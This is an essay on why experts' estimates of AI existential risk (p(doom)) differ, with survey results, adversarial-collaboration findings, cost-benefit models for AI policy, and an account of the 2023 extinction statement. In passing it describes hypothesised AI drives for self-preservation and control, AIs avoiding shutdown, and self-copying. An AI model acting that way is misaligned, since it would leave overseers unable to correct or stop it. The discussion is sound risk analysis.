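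A number near the middle may also mean only that the person doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that you know has a star on one of its six sides and might have one on three others. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether one could. Two researchers with the same knowledge could therefore say 17% and 67%. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance rather than randomness, and recommends reporting how far the evidence supports an outcome separately from how far it leaves the outcome open.

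People inside AI companies can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People outside interpret it as they would a one-in-ten chance of disaster from an aircraft or a drug.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, tests whether people who have studied the case for catastrophe find it more convincing than people who haven't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% answered. He also invited about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Of the 111 respondents, about two thirds were academics, and only about one in eleven worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in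 Cambridge where Field was working.

Field found that people's beliefs about AI tended to fall into two views. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that it would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner.

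These are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of respondents must have combined views from both sides, because 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them (the abstract gives 78%).

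The averages for each profession suggest where the disagreement is greatest. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
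| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers were far more doubtful than the others about the off switch, but only slightly more likely to expect AIs to develop dangerous drives. The groups differed more about timing and control than about the goals an advanced AI would have. The sample included so few safety researchers that their averages are only a rough guide.

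Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the theory that AIs with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. For example, an AI built to prove theorems can't do so after someone shuts it down. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" the idea, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little about it.

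People who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that concern comes from unfamiliarity with engineering.

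An experiment within the survey gives some evidence on whether reading about AI risk affects people's concern. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and people can learn only a little about the subject from five minutes of reading.

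The Harvard event in March 2026 had a larger effect on newcomers than on experts. Soares gave a short talk, and a moderator then put objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that 60% of the people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. People may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although they answered anonymously. Familiarity with the subject didn't predict people's views before the event, though it should have if ignorance were the main reason for low estimates.

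Bengio's history also suggests that ignorance doesn't fully explain the differences. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a book about the danger and still believing that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, he felt good about his work, and he was "somehow looking the other way". He already knew the argument, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the danger seem much more urgent, and he shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

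### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk could persuade each other. The project, later published as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants, so they represent one well-connected circle better than they represent AI researchers in general.

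The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each group's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows.

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

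After the discussion, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The estimates had moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

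The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar AI-testing organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, so the evidence most likely to persuade one side might not persuade the other.

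The two groups agreed about the first step in the chain. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their main disagreements were about

- how long AI would then take to far exceed humans in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
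- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups disagreed much more about the risk by 2100 than about the long run. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and counted other severe harms, such as a 50% fall in population or very low human well-being, the median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

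The definition of catastrophe was also strict. It covered only extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count.

The groups' specific disagreements reflected different assumptions about the world. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group compared AI to the arrival of humans, who wiped out large mammals on most continents. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. New data can't easily settle these differences because the two sides disagree about which past cases are relevant.

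The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held a year earlier with many more people, ended in much the same way. Participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

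The two sides' forecasting records do not settle the disagreement. On 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, which gives some reason to doubt the sceptics' expectation of slow change, but progress in AI is not the same as danger from it. The institute's later article *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of long-term risk.

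### Other people's numbers

In a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said his own impression of p(doom) was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% after considering others' views. This explains why published lists give different figures for him.

Hinton is reasonable to adjust his estimate when competent colleagues disagree, since any of them might have noticed something he missed. He hasn't published a formula, but he could use a weighted average. If he gave his own estimate of 50% a quarter of the weight and the typical AI researcher's 5% three quarters, he would arrive at about 16%.

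*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge among them, their final probabilities must be identical. But the paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and the Forecasting Research Institute's participants clearly didn't satisfy it. Someone who starts from the slow pace of history and someone who starts from the extinction of large mammals can hear the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree.

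Deference makes published estimates harder to combine. If Hinton moves his estimate towards his colleagues' and they move theirs towards his, the numbers will converge even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A journalist who counts ten such estimates as ten independent judgements will overstate the evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information, but they don't rule out conformity.

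Estimates also vary between workplaces. In a 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term questions about AI, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a median of 70% for an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intend. Respondents who named other employers gave 26%. Colleagues may have influenced one another, or the institute may attract people who are already pessimistic.

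People also don't always say what they think. In an online discussion of that survey, one researcher said they had twice given unusually low probabilities for powerful AI arriving within ten years when talking to people who might have found high ones off-putting, and had noticed only afterwards. In an earlier survey, the same researcher had worried that answering 65% when respected colleagues would probably say 10% would make the community "seem a bit weird", but had answered honestly anyway.

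The survey's organiser suggested that pessimists might understate their estimates because a scientist who calls a danger likely sounds like a doomsday prophet, while one who calls it unlikely but worth attention sounds sober. Some may also fear causing a panic that leads to badly designed laws. If such understatement were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than public statements do. The 2021 survey did, but its figures were also higher than those of three earlier anonymous surveys, so the evidence for widespread understatement is weak. People may instead exaggerate in circles where a high p(doom) is a mark of membership.

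### Allies who don't agree on the number

Campaigners who hope to agree on p(doom) before building an alliance will probably wait a long time. The Harvard results suggest that arguments can change newcomers' estimates, but the people who negotiate over AI laws have mostly heard the arguments already. Events are more likely to change their estimates, as they did Bengio's.

The two sides may not need to agree on a number. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, notes that both sides want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid catastrophe. Several of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were also uncomfortable with their label. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another put scare quotes around "risk-concerned", the other group's label, because it seemed to fit the sceptics too. A third saw no reason for governments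 to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high".

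## How a probability turns into support for a policy

That last sceptic recommended treating a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death alike. This makes sense for a cheap precaution, but an expensive one may be worth taking at 25% and not at 1%. To decide whether to support a law, a person needs to consider what it would achieve and what it would cost, as well as their p(doom).

### When a policy is worth its cost

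In a simple model, a policy is worth having if

p × r × L > c.

- p is p(doom) without the policy.
- r is the share of the risk that the policy removes.
- L is the loss from a catastrophe.
- c is the cost of the policy, including any danger it creates.

The left side is the loss that the policy can be expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the policy threshold, the p(doom) above which a person should judge the policy worth its cost:

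policy threshold = c ÷ (r × L).

Suppose L is 100, so a cost of 1 is as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The other figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Policy | Share of risk removed (r) | Cost (c) | Policy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Approval before release | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Prohibition | 0.5 | 20 | 40% |

Disclosure reduces the risk very little but has almost no drawbacks. Prohibition halves the risk, but the lost medicines, lost growth and enforcement are together as bad as a 20% chance of catastrophe.

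The next table shows what each policy is worth, after subtracting its cost, to three people who accept all these figures and differ only in their p(doom).

| Policy | Person at 5% | Person at 20% | Person at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | +0.05 | +0.35 | +1.55 |
| Approval before release | −0.5 | +1 | +7 |
| Prohibition | −17.5 | −10 | +20 |

The person at 5% supports only disclosure, the person at 20% also supports approval before release, and the person at 80% supports all three policies. Even the lowest estimate is twice the threshold for disclosure, so a campaign for disclosure doesn't need to ask its members for their p(doom). If the campaign demands approval before release, it loses the person at 5%, and if it demands prohibition, it also loses the person at 20%.

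### High estimates without a ban, low estimates with a pause

This order depends on the three people agreeing about r and c. Suppose someone at 80% thinks a ban would remove only a tenth of the risk, perhaps because secret projects would continue. The ban is worth 8 to them (0.8 × 0.1 × 100) but costs 20, so they oppose it. Their policy threshold is 200%, so they would reject the ban at any p(doom).

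Someone at 5%, on the other hand, may think that a pause would remove a fifth of the risk, with a downside of only 0.5. They support the pause because its benefit to them is 1, twice the downside. An observer who knew only what these two people wanted would probably be wrong about which of them had the higher estimate.

The person at 80% in the table may oppose a law they think would do some good. Legislators have limited time, and after passing one AI law they may consider the problem dealt with. Disclosure is worth 1.55 to this person and prohibition is worth 20, so if a disclosure law made a later prohibition more than about eight percentage points less likely (1.55 ÷ 20), they would do better to oppose it. The person at 20% hopes for a law requiring approval before release, which is worth 1 to them, so they should accept disclosure unless it makes the approval law more than 35 points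 less likely. The person at 5% wants nothing stronger than disclosure, so they have no reason to oppose it in the hope of a later law.

So the most worried member of a coalition may be the first to leave it over a modest bill. But that member may also support the bill if a weak law makes a strong one more likely. For instance, companies' incident reports might alarm legislators, or a small testing office might grow into a regulator. Two people who both put p(doom) at 80% can disagree about whether a weak law would help pass a strong one, because that depends on politics rather than AI.

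### When the state is also a danger

In a LessWrong discussion about whether regulating AI is unsafe, one participant argued that strong regulation could cause an existential catastrophe. People with a p(doom) of 10% had until recently been natural allies of people above 80%, they wrote. But the rules that the more worried group considers sufficient might lead to totalitarianism, or put AI in the hands of governments that are worse at alignment than companies. The participant wasn't sure how likely this was, but thought it could be likely enough to end the alliance.

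Suppose one person puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and another puts it at 80%, and both agree that a ban would halve that risk but add a six-percentage-point chance of permanent tyranny. Leaving aside the ban's other drawbacks, the first person expects it to raise the total risk to about 11%, while the second expects it to cut the total to about 46%. The first person therefore has to regard the second's main demand as a threat to humanity, even though both want to prevent an existential catastrophe and agree about how dangerous the state is.

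The participant also quoted another researcher's advice that people who think everything is doomed should try not to make things worse. If they are right, humanity probably loses anyway, so its best hope is that they are wrong. In that case, drastic action by them would do harm.

One reply was that supporters of regulation know that governments often fail, but think that unregulated AI would be worse. Surgery often goes badly too, but it still makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it. This is a good answer for someone whose p(doom) is 80%, but a much weaker one for someone at 10%, who doesn't think the patient will probably die.

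The same person asked for an example of a rule that people above 80% seriously advocate and that might plausibly lead to totalitarianism. This person's own minimum was to require companies to tell the public what their AI systems can do and what goals the systems are supposed to have. The maximum was a single AGI project under the United Nations, in which a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run. Few people would consider the reporting requirement tyrannical, but a world monopoly on the most powerful technology is closer to what the critic feared.

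Another participant thought people should ally with those who want the same policies, whether or not they share a belief in existential risk, and pointed out that many serious proposals fall well short of a full pause.

Others argued about whether AI itself would bring tyranny. One person, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause partly because they thought AGI would make totalitarianism more likely and people needed time to prevent it. A critic expected any actual pause to stop open research while governments and large companies continued in secret, which would concentrate power and remove little of the risk.

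The original argument seems sound for policies that require a very powerful state, such as a worldwide ban with intrusive enforcement. It gives people with a p(doom) of 10% and people with a p(doom) of 80% little reason to disagree about disclosure or outside testing. The chance of permanent tyranny is also at least as hard to estimate as p(doom), so people may choose a figure that fits their existing opinion of governments.

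### Trust, rivalry and timing

Trust affects both r and c. Someone who expects AI companies to be careful will think a law adds little safety, and someone who expects officials to be incompetent will think it adds danger. So a person with a high p(doom) may prefer to leave AI to the companies, while a person with a low one may want the government to end the companies' race.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 US national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did. They apparently had more confidence in model testing than in the institutions that would have to carry it out. About three quarters gave testing one of the top two ratings for its effectiveness against catastrophic risks. But in their written answers, many said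 that the government lacked the expertise to test AI systems independently, and several feared that companies would take advantage of this to shape policy for profit.

Rivalry with China can make a policy less effective. Growiec and Prettner point out that even if the United States ended the race among its own companies, the effort would fail if China and others did not cooperate. Suppose a US ban would remove half the risk if China joined and a tenth if it didn't, and someone puts the chance of China joining at 30%. The average r is 0.22, and the policy threshold rises from 40% to 91%. Even the person who puts p(doom) at 80% would reject the ban, although they would still want a treaty.

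The practitioners in the IST survey seem to have reasoned similarly. They rated international coordination the least effective of the approaches listed, yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Rivalry makes agreements both harder to reach and more valuable. In the survey, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk.

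Timelines matter because a law that takes five years to work does nothing about an AI that arrives in three. They matter even more for a pause, because its value depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that stops making its AI more capable for a while and then resumes the same path. During the pause, the company takes no new risky steps, but existing AI systems remain dangerous. The pause therefore reduces total risk only if people learn enough about safety in the meantime. If they learn nothing, it increases total risk by adding months of danger from existing systems.

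In this model, if safety knowledge grows at a rate m per month, the danger during a pause of δ months equals that of

(1 − e^(−mδ)) ÷ m

months at the initial level. With m at 0.05, a 12-month pause adds as much danger as about nine months at the initial level. The pause is worthwhile if what people learn makes later development safer by more than that. So someone who thinks alignment research is making no progress may reject a pause for that reason, even with a very high p(doom).

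The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, has modelled how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers reach AGI, when researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

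The median practitioner in the IST survey expected systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains around 2032. Someone who accepts both that date and Bostrom's argument could oppose a pause in 2026 and demand one in 2032 without changing their p(doom). Campaigners who want a pause now would see that person as an opponent, though they disagree only about when to pause.

### How much danger the benefits justify

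Much of the cost of a prohibition lies in the benefits that people would give up. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much risk those benefits could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should continue as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth rate,

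where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. In the United States that multiple is about six, because policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. Another year of AI then costs 6% and brings 10%, so society should go on. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, and it should stop at once. A difference of one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision.

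As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so at some point they should stop using AI. The stopping point depends on relative risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it equals 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and Jones finds that society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it equals 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

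Growiec and Prettner compare 30% yearly growth after an AI takeover with 1.75% growth without one, and ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept to get the faster growth. With a discount rate of 3% a year, their results are even more sensitive to risk aversion.

| Relative risk aversion | Total risk accepted (Jones) | Immediate risk accepted (Growiec and Prettner) |
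|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | not given |

Two people with a p(doom) of 5% could thus reach opposite conclusions about building the technology because they value extra wealth differently. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave, but admit that nobody knows whether these apply to human extinction. They add that a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take the risk, may make the actual decision.

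For policies that make AI safer without stopping it, the thresholds are much lower. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a formula much like p × r × L. It multiplies the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of the lives at stake. Jones takes an extinction risk of 1%, assumes that raising spending by 1% would cut that risk by at least a hundredth of 1%, and values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these gives

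0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

or about 1.8% of GDP. In a fuller version of the model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even without counting future generations. The exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A person with a p(doom) of 1% could easily support such spending, and join people at 80% in asking for it.

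### Whose lives count

Jones's caution about economic growth weakens if AI also helps people live longer, because longer lives are a benefit of the same kind as avoiding extinction. Bostrom takes this argument much further, assuming that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People would then live longer on average if it were launched immediately than if it were never launched, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

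The 97% figure compares launching now only with never launching, and waiting may be better than either. In Bostrom's model, people face a one-in-forty chance of dying each year before launch. If the risk from launching is 50%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers it by five points, so people should wait. At a risk of 5%, the same work lowers it by only half a point, less than the roughly 2.3 points needed to justify waiting, so they should launch at once. Someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore support a delay if their p(doom) is high enough.

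A participant in the LessWrong discussion made a similar comparison using the share of the world's population that dies each year, about 0.7%. If AGI would prevent those deaths, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers p(doom) by more than 0.7 percentage points. That threshold is 7% of the risk for someone whose p(doom) is 10%, but less than 1% of the risk for someone at 80%. The participant's own p(doom) was not much above 10%, and they were open to a one-year pause but not yet convinced it would help.

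In Bostrom's analysis, older people should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, other things equal, because they have less time to wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, at 58, thinks instead that the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. He objected in *full speed ahead* that pushing AI forward in present circumstances was "abhorrent".

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people who don't exist yet. In a forum post introducing the paper, he explains that he had planned to consider them too but didn't want to make it even longer, and that other factors would also matter in deciding which timeline is best overall. His earlier work found that if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile when they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

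In the policy threshold model, counting future generations increases L. If L rises from 100 to 1,000 and the costs stay the same, every threshold falls to a tenth of what it was. The threshold for prohibition drops from 40% to 4%, so even the person whose p(doom) is 5% supports it. But the thresholds fall this way only when the costs are ordinary ones, such as slower growth. If a ban might lead to permanent tyranny, future generations would suffer that too, so the cost c grows along with L. Concern for the distant future therefore can't reconcile the people at 10% and 80% who disagree about state power.

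Delay can also expose future generations to other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology. Delaying it would therefore tend to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined. A person with a p(doom) of 5% might favour delay if they thought the world was otherwise fairly safe, but oppose it if they expected engineered pandemics.

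### When officials give both numbers

The IST survey is unusual because respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe and also said how much risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050, which is far less than an existential catastrophe, so these estimates are not p(doom). Among respondents, 26% put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% or more, while a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

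Respondents disagreed widely about how much risk was acceptable. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. A further 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. These limits concern the pursuit of AI leadership as a whole rather than a particular law, so they are not policy thresholds.

Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it in a lower one. IST combined the first two figures and reported that 61% judged the risk to be at or above the level they found acceptable. Since the answers were ranges, some of the 16% may have thought the risk slightly below their limit. The 61% amounts to 34 people, less than a third of everyone who took part, although the survey's foreword attributes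 their view to "a majority of respondents".

The sample may also lean towards concern. IST recruited people through its professional networks and their suggestions, and it had support from the Future of Life Institute, which backs a prohibition on superintelligence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably includes too many people who see AI as an important policy issue.

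When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% preferred a balance. Those leaning towards safety numbered about 36, roughly as many as the 34 who put the risk at or above their limit. The two groups could be largely the same people. The published totals don't show whether they are, so they don't establish that many people consider the risk unacceptable without wanting more caution.

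IST suggests that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits, whatever the odds, than to agree on an acceptable level of risk. Nearly all the practitioners (96%) agreed on one such limit, that humans, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

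## How people with different estimates sign the same statement

The practitioners in the IST survey could agree on a rule about nuclear weapons without settling how dangerous AI is. Similarly, people with different estimates of p(doom) can sign the same public statement if it names a priority or an action and leaves out the probability and the reasons.

### Agreeing on a result without agreeing on why

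The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstract question divides them, they turn to a more particular one. For example, two judges might both let a protest march go ahead, one because she values democratic debate and the other because he distrusts the police.

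People may also accept an abstract phrase but disagree about what it requires in practice. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives "freedom of speech" as an example and argues that such phrases are crucial to making constitutions.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that people who worry about AI's present harms cooperate with people who worry about much more advanced systems, without either group giving up its views. For instance, both might support limits on publishing research that others could misuse, one group because it fears crime and disinformation and the other because it fears the open development of very powerful AI.

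Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. The dispute over p(doom) is hard to resolve, since eight weeks of structured argument in 2023 barely moved either side. But the two sides also disagree about whether the problem is urgent. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years could reasonably prefer to keep arguing, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that others may contest their assumption of urgency.

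### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a sentence instead of a longer letter. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. The table goes through its wording phrase by phrase.

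| Words | What a signer accepts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating" | People can and should make the risk smaller | How, by how much and at what cost |
| "the risk of extinction" | AI might kill everyone | How likely this is, and by when |
| "from AI" | AI would be the cause | Whether the AI acts on its own or people misuse it |
| "should be a global priority" | The danger deserves serious attention worldwide | Who must act, and what they should give up |
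| "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | AI belongs among the dangers that governments already prepare for | Whether it is more or less dangerous than the others |

Someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 90% can both accept everything in the middle column. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 90% chance to 7.2 billion. Most people would call either a priority. Even 0.12%, the median sceptic's final estimate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration (for a slightly broader outcome), amounts to nearly 10 million. The person at 90% may think "alongside" greatly understates the risk, but can still agree that AI deserves at least as much attention as pandemics.

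The signers' actual estimates varied nearly as much. Hinton, who later said his own impression was above 50%, signed, as did Bengio, who that year put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he didn't know the percentage or the timescale, only that the chance wasn't zero. He would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits, but he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk.

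The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, but two days later he denied that AI poses a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and took the statement to mean that AI should be taken seriously but was no reason to panic. He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction". So a signature doesn't reliably show that the signer's p(doom) is even above zero.

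Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war probably helped attract signers. When a reader of the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* asked why it didn't mention climate change, others replied that many people would refuse to rank AI with climate, and that in the United States the comparison would provoke both left and right. The same reader pointed out that the world handles pandemics and nuclear weapons badly, so treating AI the same way would offer little reassurance. Schneier had found the comparison easy to accept for much the same reason, writing that matching the effort spent on future pandemics was "a really low bar".

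### What the signers had not promised

Neither Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, nor Meta's leaders had signed the statement when it came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, respected Hinton and Bengio but wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Anyone who agrees with Ng and reads the statement literally has to reject it.

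Other critics accepted that the risk might exist but disputed that reducing it should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and that AI's present harms are much more urgent than extinction. They also object to the phrase "from AI", which they think suggests a machine acting on its own, when a person using AI could do the same damage much sooner. They add that if the signers really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. They infer that most signers think runaway AI is some way off.

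The inference is plausible, but the demand to shut down doesn't follow from a high p(doom) alone. A company leader with an estimate of 20% may believe that rivals would carry on, so closing one company would remove little of the risk. That belief also suits a leader who wants to keep the company open, and outsiders couldn't tell from the statement whether a signatory held it sincerely. Signing didn't commit a chief executive to stop training larger models.

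The statement also did not commit its signers to supporting any law. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported government licences for the makers of the largest models that month, and he and two colleagues proposed an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy, but another signer could oppose both. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the organisers had avoided a long list of policies because it would dilute the message. They wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies.

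Some readers suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture. Commenters on the announcement replied that most of the signers were academics, who had no AI company to protect. This is a good answer for the list as a whole, but it explains little about why the executives signed. One commenter suspected that professors signed because a statement about extinction let them express concern without changing anything about the harms their own work contributed to.

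### A letter with a demand

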